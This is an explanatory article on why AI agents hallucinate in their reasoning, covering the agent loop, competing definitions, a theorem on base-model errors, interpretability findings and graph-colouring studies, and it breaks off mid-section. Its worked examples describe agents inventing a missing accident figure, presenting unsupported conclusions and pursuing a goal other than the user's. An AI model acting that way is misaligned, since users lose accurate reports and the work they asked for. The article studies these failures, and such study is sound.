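# Why AI agents hallucinate in their reasoning: missing knowledge, misread tasks and misplaced goals

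## What hallucinated reasoning is and where it starts

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can serve as a chatbot, which answers one message at a time, or as an agent, which works through a job in many steps. An agent searches files, runs code and fills in forms, and it reads what comes back before picking the next step. In September 2025 the software developer Simon Willison proposed that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition he thought engineers could finally agree on. A tool is any outside program the model can call, such as a web search or a spreadsheet.

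Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they present content as true when nothing in the facts, the task or the agent's own record supports it. The word implies no intent to deceive. When a chatbot hallucinates, it gives the reader a false statement, which the reader may not catch. An agent acts on what it generates, so a figure it invents early in a job can end up in a calculation and then in a recommendation. A reasoning hallucination occurs in the agent's plan, its inferences or its understanding of the task, not only in its final answer. Finding one requires reading the trajectory, which is the full record of the thoughts the model wrote down, the actions it took and the observations it got back.

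*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for agent hallucinations, describes a case from a simulated workplace. An agent had to tell several colleagues that their passwords were invalid. It wrote to Mike Chen, then tried to open the chat with Mark Johnson, but formatted the click command incorrectly. The screen still showed Mike's chat, but the agent acted as if the page had changed and sent Mark's password to Mike.

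### The agent loop

The most explicit account of the loop comes from a survey of the field by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. They borrow the mathematics of the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting in a world that one can see only in part. The world has a true state, s, which the agent never sees directly. The agent has a goal g from the user and a belief state b, its current picture of its situation. Leaving out rewards and the details of memory, one turn of the loop at time t runs like this:

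- **Plan:** pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g). The agent makes a plan from its belief and the goal.
- **Action:** aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ). It turns the plan into something executable, usually a tool call.
- **Change in the world:** the state moves from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, with probabilities that depend on sₜ and aₜ.
- **Observation:** oₜ₊₁ = Z(sₜ₊₁, bₜ, aₜ). The agent reads part of the new state.
- **Updated belief:** bₜ₊₁ combines the old belief with the action and the observation.

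"Belief" is a technical term here. An agent's belief is spread across the text in the model's context, the knowledge stored in its parameters during training, and whatever it can look up. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's memory in roughly the same way.

The true state s doesn't appear in the first two lines. The plan depends only on the belief and the goal, so an agent with a false belief plans as fluently as one with a true belief. Only the observation can correct a false belief, but the update also takes the old belief bₜ as an input. This fairly describes the Mike and Mark case, where the correct information was on the screen but the agent interpreted it on the assumption that its click had worked.

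Lin and colleagues then split the planning line into three stages of reasoning. The agent infers what the user wants, I = Understand(b₀, g). It breaks that intention into smaller ones, either all at once or one per turn, Iₜ = Decompose(bₜ, I). Then it makes a concrete plan for each part, pₜ = Plan(bₜ, Iₜ). A reasoning hallucination, for them, is a plan that looks plausible but is logically flawed or unsupported, and it can arise at any of these stages. Their examples are homely:

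- **Understanding the goal.** A user asks for a restaurant suitable for dining with elderly people, and the agent recommends one that specialises in very spicy crayfish.
- **Breaking it into parts.** A user wants a picnic for ten with at most 500 yuan spent on food. The agent divides the job into choosing a venue and buying the food, with no step for adding up the cost.
- **Planning a part.** The agent picks a lawn because it is open all day, and never establishes that the lawn permits picnics.

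The restaurant and lawn examples involve something like a false belief. The picnic plan asserts nothing false but lacks a step, and stricter researchers would classify it as bad planning. The scheme also has a gap. All three stages concern what the agent should do next, and none covers drawing conclusions from results. Lin and colleagues put mistakes about cause and effect under planning, which is a slightly odd place for them. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies invented facts and misaligned subgoals as planning hallucinations, and incorrect inferences as reasoning hallucinations. So "reasoning hallucination" covers different errors in the two works.

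A hallucination can also start before the step at which it becomes visible. Aghzal and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites and gave it a list of the possible actions on each page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, for example, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link. It usually invented an element called Search, Explore or Find that fitted its strategy. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written a word. The classifier predicted whether the coming action would be invented with an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. This suggests that part of the error is already in place before the model writes the action, though the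 researchers admit that it is far from a full explanation, and the one-in-three rate comes from a weak model.

### A factory with a missing figure

In an invented example, a safety manager at a company with several factories gives an agent access to the shared files and asks it to explain why the accident rate at the Northgate factory changed between 2024 and 2025. The files include Northgate's 2025 rate, 3.1 accidents per 100 workers, but not its 2024 rate. They also include the rates for both years at another factory called Southgate, a note that Northgate's staff took a safety training course in January 2025, and a half-written report with untidy formatting.

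Without the 2024 figure, nobody can tell from these files whether the rate rose or fell, let alone why. A good agent would point this out and ask for the number. There are at least four worse ways to respond.

**The agent makes up the figure.** It writes in its notes that the 2024 rate was 4.2, and then treats the fall from 4.2 to 3.1 as something to explain. In terms of the loop, its belief now contains an entry that didn't come from any observation.

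**It reads the wrong factory's file.** The agent takes the number from Southgate's file, where the 2024 rate really was 4.2. The tool worked. The error is in the plan, if the agent chose the wrong file, or in the belief update, if it stored the number under the wrong factory's name. The agent now has the same belief about Northgate as if it had made the figure up, and the finished report could be identical word for word, so a reader can tell the two cases apart only from the trajectory.

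**It credits the training course without evidence.** Suppose the manager finds the missing number and the rate did fall. The agent notes that the fall came after the course and concludes that the course worked. Its belief about the timing is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because new machinery or a change in what the factory counts as an accident could also have lowered the rate.

**It polishes the report.** The agent corrects the headings, tidies the tables and returns a well-formatted document that doesn't explain anything. All its beliefs about the files may be correct. In the equations, the goal g is fixed because it belongs to the user, but the agent works from the intention it inferred and the parts it divided that intention into, which can differ from g. This difference between the agent's goal and the user's is called goal misalignment. If the agent started with the right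 goal and lost it along the way, it is called goal drift.

Real runs often mix types of hallucination. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) collected 225 trajectories of agents on industrial maintenance tasks and had human reviewers mark the hallucinations by type. Of the runs with hallucinations, 48.7% contained more than one type. An agent that makes up the 2024 rate will quite likely credit the training course as well.

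### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about which of the four failures count as hallucination. Part of the disagreement is older than agents and concerns what a claim should agree with. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates faithfulness, which is agreement with the material the model was given, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. By the time of *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), this had become the main distinction in the subject. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary stating that water is odourless would be factual but unfaithful. In the factory, an agent that copies a typing error out of the 2025 file is faithful to the file but wrong about the world, while an agent that guesses the 2024 rate is unfaithful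 even if the guess is correct.

Lin and colleagues give the widest definition of hallucination in agents, counting any fictitious or erroneous operation that stems from overconfident behaviour in reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication. This covers all four factory failures, but it also covers almost any other error. Overconfidence is meant to separate hallucinations from other errors, but the survey gives no way to measure it, and its list of causes includes lens distortion in a camera, which has nothing to do with the agent's confidence.

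Zhang and colleagues use a much narrower definition, under which an action is hallucinated only if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or what the agent currently observes. They treat other bad actions as ordinary mistakes, which can come from flawed logic or a lack of domain knowledge, among other causes. The invented figure, the wrong file and the polished report are all hallucinations under this definition. The training course is less clear. If the agent claims that the files show the effect, it misrepresents an observation, but if it reasons badly from true premises, it has made an ordinary mistake.

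Liu, Yang and colleagues consider trajectories that end in a coherent, plausible answer, and call a trajectory τ hallucinated when its answer y(τ) differs from the known correct answer. This definition is easy to apply but has two awkward consequences. An arithmetic slip counts as a hallucination if it makes the answer wrong, and an agent that credits the training course without evidence has not hallucinated if the course really was the cause.

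The definitions can place the failure in a single run at different steps. When several steps contain errors, Liu, Yang and colleagues blame the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right result. In the Mike and Mark example, that would be the malformed click. Zhang and colleagues attribute the click to limited knowledge of how web pages work, so they count it as a wrong action and place the hallucination one step later, when the agent assumes that the page has changed.

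Other researchers call a detail hallucinated if the agent had no support for it, even if it turns out to be correct. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, study agents that fill in the details of tool calls. If a user asks only to fly to Sydney and the agent enters a date, they count the date as a hallucination even if it is the one the user wanted, because the user never supplied it, explicitly or implicitly. Zhang and colleagues can't easily call that date a hallucination, since they treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, apply a similar idea to programming agents, which can invent a requirement, such as deleting all entries older than thirty days, or a fact about the software they are working with. They too count such inventions as hallucinations whether or not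 the finished program passes its tests.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as a claim that is false in a reference world, meaning whatever the claim has to agree with, and they require that world to be stated. Under this definition, an agent that has correct beliefs but ignores its goal has failed to follow instructions, so the polished report is not a hallucination. The invented figure is harder to classify. Judged against the factory's real accident history, "the 2024 rate was 4.2" is false unless the agent happened to guess correctly. Judged against the files alone, it is neither true nor false, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues would mark it unknown and not automatically a hallucination. An unstated choice of reference world can therefore change whether even the most obvious fabrication of the four counts as a hallucination.

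Whether an error counts as a hallucination may also depend on how firmly the agent asserts it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for confident errors, so an agent that writes "I am not sure, but the 2024 rate may have been about 4" has not hallucinated. They surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination, and 23 agreed that confident errors should be kept apart from expressions of uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The grading rules of *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software, go further and separate inventions asserted as truth from unchecked guesses and from failures of logic. A human grader would have to decide whether the 4.2 in the agent's notes was an assertion or a guess, and the notes may not make that clear.

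### Whether missing knowledge is a cause at all

So far the missing fact has been a number that no one could expect the model to know. In a second version of the example, the files give Northgate's accidents and hours worked for both years, and the agent has to calculate the accident rates. The files don't contain the formula and the model recalls it wrongly, so the agent produces two wrong rates and an explanation that fits them.

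This is a knowledge gap if the model can't supply the formula even when asked for it alone. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) gives a way to check. A second model finds the step where the reasoning went wrong. If the error is factual, the second model rewrites the fact as a separate question, and the original model answers it without the surrounding material. A wrong answer means a knowledge gap, while a right answer means the model could produce the fact but got it wrong in context, a problem that needs different remedies.

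Suppose the check confirms a gap in the agent's knowledge. Lin and colleagues would count the result as a hallucination, since they list confident planning beyond the limits of one's knowledge as a cause. Liu, Yang and colleagues would too, provided the final explanation is wrong. Zhang and colleagues would not, because they don't class wrong actions caused by a lack of domain knowledge as hallucinations.

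| Failure | Lin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Liu, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up the 2024 rate | Yes | Yes, nothing in the files supports it | If the final answer is wrong |
| Reads Southgate's file | Yes | Yes, it misreads what it observed | If the final answer is wrong |
| Credits the course without evidence | Yes | Doubtful, may be plain bad logic | Only if the conclusion is wrong |
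| Polishes the report | Yes | Yes, it pursues an irrelevant goal | If the report passes for an answer |
| Misremembers the formula | Yes, if confident | No, it lacks domain knowledge | If the final answer is wrong |

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between not knowing something and failing to stick to the information at hand, though missing knowledge can still play a part in a hallucination. In another of their cases, a colleague asks the agent something it has no information about, and it answers "1-2 weeks". They count this as a hallucination because the agent could have seen that nothing in front of it supplied an answer. The distinction makes sense because teaching a model more facts won't make it read the screen, and they suspect it may even encourage the model to trust its memory over the screen. But the distinction isn't sharp, since the misremembered formula is also content that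 the agent generated with no support in its instructions, history or observations.

The choice of definition affects what the published numbers measure. When Zhang and colleagues built their tests, they reviewed the trajectories by hand and removed the failures caused by missing domain knowledge, so their hallucination rates don't measure how often a knowledge gap leads to an error. Liu, Yang and colleagues include questions of general knowledge and judge by the answer, so their count can include knowledge gaps, along with mistakes that many people wouldn't call hallucinations. For anyone who wants to know the causes, it seems better to ask first whether a claim had any support, and then why the agent made it, using a definition that doesn't rule out any of the causes in advance.

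## Missing knowledge and misremembered facts

The agent in the factory example needs a formula to calculate accident rates. A common American one multiplies the number of accidents by 200,000, roughly the hours 100 full-time employees work in a year, and divides by the hours the factory's staff worked. With 31 accidents in two million hours, Northgate's rate is 3.1. An agent that instead multiplies by 1,000,000, the multiplier used in some other safety statistics, gets 15.5. The model may not know the right multiplier, or it may know it and still write the wrong one in the middle of a long job.

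### Why true text can produce false statements

Models pick up most of their facts in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict a huge collection of text. The result is a base model, which developers then train to answer questions and follow instructions. Some of the text is wrong, and models repeat its mistakes. But in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain assumptions a base model would make false statements even if all its training text were true. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

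The proof compares writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Writing is in a sense harder, because the writer has to avoid every false statement it could have written. So a model that can't judge whether statements about a topic are true will also make errors when it writes about it.

To use a model as a judge, Kalai and colleagues look at the probabilities it assigns. Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible false ones, and |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. The model takes a test in which half of the items are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random picks from E. It accepts an item as valid if it assigns the item a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. If m is the share of items it misjudges, and err is the probability that a statement it writes is false, then:

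**err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ**

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures calibration, or how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Here, δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the source text.

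The bound follows from the two ways the model can misclassify a statement. If it accepts a false statement, it has assigned that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, it has assigned them too little probability, and the missing probability must be on other statements. Good calibration means it can't be on the statements the model accepts. The true statements the model rejects can hold at most |V|/|E| in total, so nearly all of the missing probability is on false statements. The bound has a factor of 2 because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

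### The birthday example in numbers

Suppose people ask a base model for birthdays, and 20% of the questions are about people whose birthdays never appeared in its training text. The model can't infer a birthday from a name. Ignoring leap years, each question has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the threshold for accepting an answer is 1/364.

The model answers correctly about everyone else, and for a stranger it spreads its guesses evenly over all 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so when the model is used as a judge, it rejects every stranger's true birthday. These birthdays make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so m = 10%. The model is well calibrated at this threshold, so δ = 0. The bound then gives err ≥ 20% − 2/364, or about 19.5%, which is close to the actual error rate of 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

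A more cautious model could answer "I don't know" about every stranger and never write anything false. The bound permits this because δ rises to 20%. If birthday questions in the source text always come with a date, the cautious model assigns zero probability to dates that occur there. Pretraining penalises this heavily because its loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over text from the source, where p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text x. As p̂(x) approaches zero, −log p̂(x) grows without limit. Kalai and colleagues show that δ measures how steeply the loss changes as one scales the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together. If δ isn't zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, and training should normally find it.

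In practice nobody can list the people missing from a training set. Kalai and colleagues estimate their share with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people who appear there only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people who don't appear there at all. The method uses the facts seen once to estimate how many are missing, and the theorem doesn't show that a model gets the facts seen once wrong.

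For N training statements, of which a share sr concern people who appear once, the theorem gives this bound with a probability of at least 99%:

**err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

With sr = 20%, δ = 0 and 100 million statements, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million statements it is less than 8%, and with ten thousand the bound gives no guaranteed minimum. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in the 100-million case, so for large training sets the guaranteed minimum is close to the best achievable rate.

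The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors, that the facts follow no pattern, that each fact has only one wording and that the questions resemble those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors in practice, since real text contains mistakes and people can phrase a fact in many ways. The assumption that the model is calibrated matters more for agents, because it describes base models rather than finished products. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. A finished product need not be calibrated in this sense. For example, a system that answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Later training can also teach a model to abstain, although grading that rewards guesses discourages this. The theorem therefore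 sets no minimum rate of false statements for agents, though it gives good reason to expect such statements from a base model.

It also doesn't explain the wrong multiplier, since a standard formula probably appears many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest other causes for other errors, such as false statements in the training text or a model poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", possibly because it processes text in chunks larger than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted one.

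### Signals for unfamiliar names

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns directions, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

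The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown names, and chose the directions that best separated the two across all four categories. One was active on familiar names and another on unfamiliar ones, including Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

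A direction can be active on unfamiliar names without affecting what the model does, so Ferrando and colleagues tested for an effect by adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activity while it processed a question. They used the chat version of the smallest Gemma model and 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it already refused to answer. Adding the unfamiliar-name direction made it refuse almost all of them, while adding the familiar-name direction made it refuse slightly fewer than usual. For example, it normally declined to answer questions about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the familiar-name direction was added. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the unfamiliar-name direction.

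They had found both directions in the base model, before any training to refuse. Chat training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use. The signal also affects recall. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, normally carry facts from the position of the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unfamiliar names, and adding the unfamiliar-name direction made them attend less even to names the model knew.

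Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, seems to have a similar mechanism, with refusal as the default. Features that lead to a refusal are active whenever a user asks something. An unfamiliar name strengthens them, while a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress them. The model declines to name the sport Michael Batkin plays, since it doesn't recognise the name, but it answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan. Artificially strengthening the "known answer" features during the Batkin question makes the model name a sport more or less at random, sometimes chess. Weakening them during the Jordan question sometimes makes it sound unsure.

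This mechanism can fail when a question about a familiar name requires an unfamiliar fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. An agent could make the same mistake if asked for a famous company's accident rate when only the number is unfamiliar.

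These signals explain only part of the behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues had to add directions at about twice the normal strength of the model's activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make it refuse the Jordan question. Models also use these signals poorly. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma directly whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards yes. But a different direction, which they measured in a small Gemma chat model before it answered, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73.

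### Errors about facts the model can supply

An invented answer about Wilson Brown is a clear case of missing knowledge, but most of the errors in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* were of a different kind. The paper tested two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on a sample of 2,500 problems from a mathematics dataset. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, acted as judge and located the first serious error in each wrong solution. The judge then turned that error into a separate question for the original model, unless the error contradicted something earlier, such as a number in the problem.

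Among the hallucinated cases, the model got the separate question right nearly 70% of the time. The researchers repeated the analysis for the Instruct model with a second judge, GPT-OSS-120B:

| Result for Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Error contradicts earlier text | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| Fact also wrong when asked alone | 3.8% | 4.4% |
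| Fact right when asked alone | 22.8% | 21.0% |

Under the second judge, about 59% of the errors (21.0 of 35.6 percentage points) concerned facts the model could supply. Knowledge gaps made up only 11% or 12% of the errors under either judge. The causes rank in the same order under both judges, but the "nearly 70%" figure depends on which judge is used.

A bigger problem is that the problems are mathematical, so a "fact" can be a calculation step, such as the value of a² + b² when a + b = 5 and ab = 6. In one example, a related model listed the proper divisors of 220 correctly but added them up to 304 instead of 284. This is an addition error rather than a forgotten fact, and the model might well have added correctly on a second try.

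The procedure doesn't separate the effect of context from ordinary inconsistency. Suppose a model gets one kind of step wrong one time in ten, at random. If it retries each failed step as a separate question, it will succeed nine times in ten, and the test will attribute 90% of its errors to the context even though context played no part. A fair comparison would also let the model retry the step with the original reasoning still in its context, but the researchers report no such control.

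They do have other evidence that context can interfere. They told the large Qwen model to add irrelevant details to mathematics problems without changing the answers. On simple school problems, the Instruct model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1%, and the Thinking model's from 94.8% to 81.5%. If the added details really were harmless, this shows that surrounding text can disrupt a calculation the model can do. But text added to a question isn't the same as a model's own reasoning.

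The researchers also trained the Instruct model to favour steps that agreed with its other attempts at the same problem. Errors about facts the model could supply fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all examples, while knowledge gaps hardly changed. This fits the idea that the model already had the knowledge, but the training also rewarded correct final answers, so favouring agreement may not explain the whole drop.

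There is better evidence for ordinary facts and much stronger models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the original passage up to the missing detail, then having it complete the sentence or answer a question about that detail. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, using two wordings in each direction. For example, a model might have to name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, and also the band that played its first gig at that club.

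The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a reasoning trace they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Smaller models lacked far more of the facts. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 was missing 85%, compared with 23% for the largest.

Part of this gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either of two tasks with the passage in view, but as known only if it succeeds at all four questions. But the definitions can't explain why recall varies so much with the type of fact. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 63.3% from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited. Most models also did worse on reverse questions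 than on direct ones, but not when the questions were multiple choice, so they could recognise answers they couldn't produce.

These results are probably compatible with the birthday theorem, where rare facts are missing. Even a Wikipedia page with few visitors may have been copied many times by other websites, so its facts are much less rare than a birthday that appears in one local obituary or nowhere. For an agent, the wrong multiplier looks more like a failure of recall, while an obscure supplier's address may be missing.

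### Longer reasoning can improve recall

A long reasoning trace mostly helps a model answer simple factual questions, even though surrounding text can disrupt its recall of a known fact. When Calderon and colleagues turned reasoning on, models built for it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. They recovered at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored, which suggests that reasoning mainly helped them retrieve facts they had already stored. The strongest models still failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

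Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps models recall facts. They used three models that can answer with or without reasoning, so the stored knowledge was the same in both cases. They asked two sets of questions, most of which needed only one fact. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured the chance that at least one of k attempts was right. Reasoning raised this chance for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions with several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, so breaking problems into parts can't be the main explanation.

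Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original trace. This raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase once helped less. Very long filler was counterproductive, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

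The content of the reasoning trace also helps. The model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but reached the right one when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers then extracted related facts like these from the traces, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. The model did much better with these facts than with the same amount of filler, and in the Nepal case the earlier kings were enough for it to find the tenth.

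A model can also recall a related fact wrongly. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check the facts in the traces. On the harder set of questions, traces with only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, against 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. On the other set, the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question and found a smaller difference.

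Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of reasoning errors, point out that this comparison doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer. Nobody inserted the false facts on purpose, so something else about those attempts, such as low confidence, could have caused both the false facts and the wrong answers. The same caution applies to the broader claim that better reasoning makes models less factual. In 58 sources, Yu and colleagues found no study showing that a specific change improved a model's reasoning and made it less reliable about facts, with everything else held equal. They add that the lack of such a study doesn't show that these changes are harmless.

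The evidence on recall is compatible with the evidence on interference, because they involve different kinds of text. Listing Nepal's kings helps a model recall the missing name, while irrelevant numbers make errors in a calculation more likely. An agent that has just written about a statistic per million hours could be more likely to use 1,000,000 by mistake in the next formula, even though its reasoning helps it recall facts on average.

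Reasoning models may not fully use this ability. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four of them on general knowledge questions and found that they recalled facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, though they need no such instruction for mathematics or coding. Further reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers also improved recall. Developers have mostly used this kind of training for mathematics and code, which may be why the models hadn't already learned to recall facts well.

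### What web search adds

An agent with web access can look up the multiplier instead of remembering it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps in difficult cases, using 950 opening questions about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. Each question starts a conversation of several turns, and the model must cite sources for its factual claims. An automated judge then looks for the cited material, reads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether it supports the claim.

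In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the best result, but it still hallucinated at a rate of about 30%. The test is deliberately hard, so this rate doesn't show how often the model hallucinates in everyday use. Newer models may do better, but search clearly hadn't solved the problem. Fan and colleagues found that models often made claims their sources didn't support. A citation can lead to a real document on the right subject that doesn't contain the claim.

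An agent can therefore find the right page and still report it wrongly. It may also not search at all if a familiar name suppresses the signal that something is missing. No experiment with Gemma or Claude 3.5 Haiku tested this in an agent, but the Karpathy error shows how it could happen. Search also finds only what someone has published. An agent could look up the formula for Northgate's accident rate, but not the 2024 accident count if the company keeps that only in its own records.

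## Misreading a task that is clearly stated

An agent can have every fact it needs and still answer a different question from the one asked. Suppose the safety manager asks for Northgate's accident rate without contractors, and the files count contractors separately. The agent reads the right file and uses the right formula, but calculates the rate for everyone on the site. The request was clear and complete, so it didn't cause the error. Such errors are hard to study in office work, where people can disagree about what a request meant. Researchers mostly use puzzles instead, because the whole task fits in a few lines and a program can check any statement about it.

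### Invented edges in graph colouring

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines called edges between some of them. Colouring a graph means giving each vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Exam timetabling is the same problem, with exams as vertices, time slots as colours and an edge between any two exams that share a student.

A square with vertices 0, 1, 2 and 3 and edges (0,1), (1,2), (2,3) and (0,3) needs only two colours, since 0 and 2 can be red while 1 and 3 are blue. If a model adds the diagonal (0,2) in its notes, vertices 0, 1 and 2 are all joined to one another and need three colours, so the model concludes that two colours can't work. Its logic is sound, but it is reasoning about a different graph from the one in the task.

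Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*, first used such problems to compare models. On the harder colourable graphs with eight vertices, ordinary models such as GPT-4o were wrong more than 60% of the time, while two reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were wrong less than 20% of the time. The researchers suspected that the remaining errors came from poor search, because a solver sometimes has to backtrack, undoing a choice and trying another. Their follow-up, *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025), tested this by comparing graphs with the same number of edges. Both reasoning models made fewer errors on the graphs that should have needed more backtracking, so the errors had to have another cause.

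The follow-up tested six reasoning models from five companies. Each prompt listed every edge of a graph and asked whether a given number of colours was enough to colour it. With four vertices and two colours, the models were wrong at most 1–2% of the time, and most of the newer ones made no errors. The researchers then tested four colours on 500 random eight-vertex graphs, 306 of which were colourable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the colourable ones wrong, while o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, made no errors in 2,500 attempts.

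When models failed, they usually classified a colourable graph as impossible to colour. Invented edges would produce this error, because an extra edge can only make a graph harder to colour. Overlooking real edges would more often lead to colourings that break the rules.

To look for invented edges directly, Heyman and Zylberberg used programs to find statements about edges in the reasoning traces, then checked the apparently false ones by hand. Where a company hid the trace, they used the explanation that came with the answer, if it was detailed enough. Every model they could check sometimes invented edges. If the invented edges had existed, 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 wrong verdicts of "impossible" would have been right, but only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at its low reasoning setting. The search missed some invented edges, so these counts are minimums, but Grok probably reached many of its wrong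 verdicts in some other way.

Many traces also contained an invented edge but did not end in a wrong verdict. Sometimes the graph was impossible to colour anyway, or the extra edge did no harm, or the model corrected its mistake.

The vertices were numbered from 0 to 7, and the edge the models invented most often was generally (6,7), followed by (5,6) and, less often, (5,7). The missing edges were spread roughly evenly over the graph, so this bias came from the models.

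### Testing whether the invented edges cause the errors

A reasoning trace need not show how a model reached its answer, so the invented edges might not have affected the verdicts. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore designed a test that needs only the final answers. They generated 400 colourable graphs with 20 to 23 edges, each of which had at least one missing edge that would make it impossible to colour if added. In the square, (0,2) is such an edge, because 0 and 2 have the same colour in every valid colouring. They then generated another 400 graphs that adding (6,7) would make impossible to colour. If models reason from invented edges, and (6,7) is the one they invent most often, they should make more errors on the first new set than on the original problems, and still more on the second.

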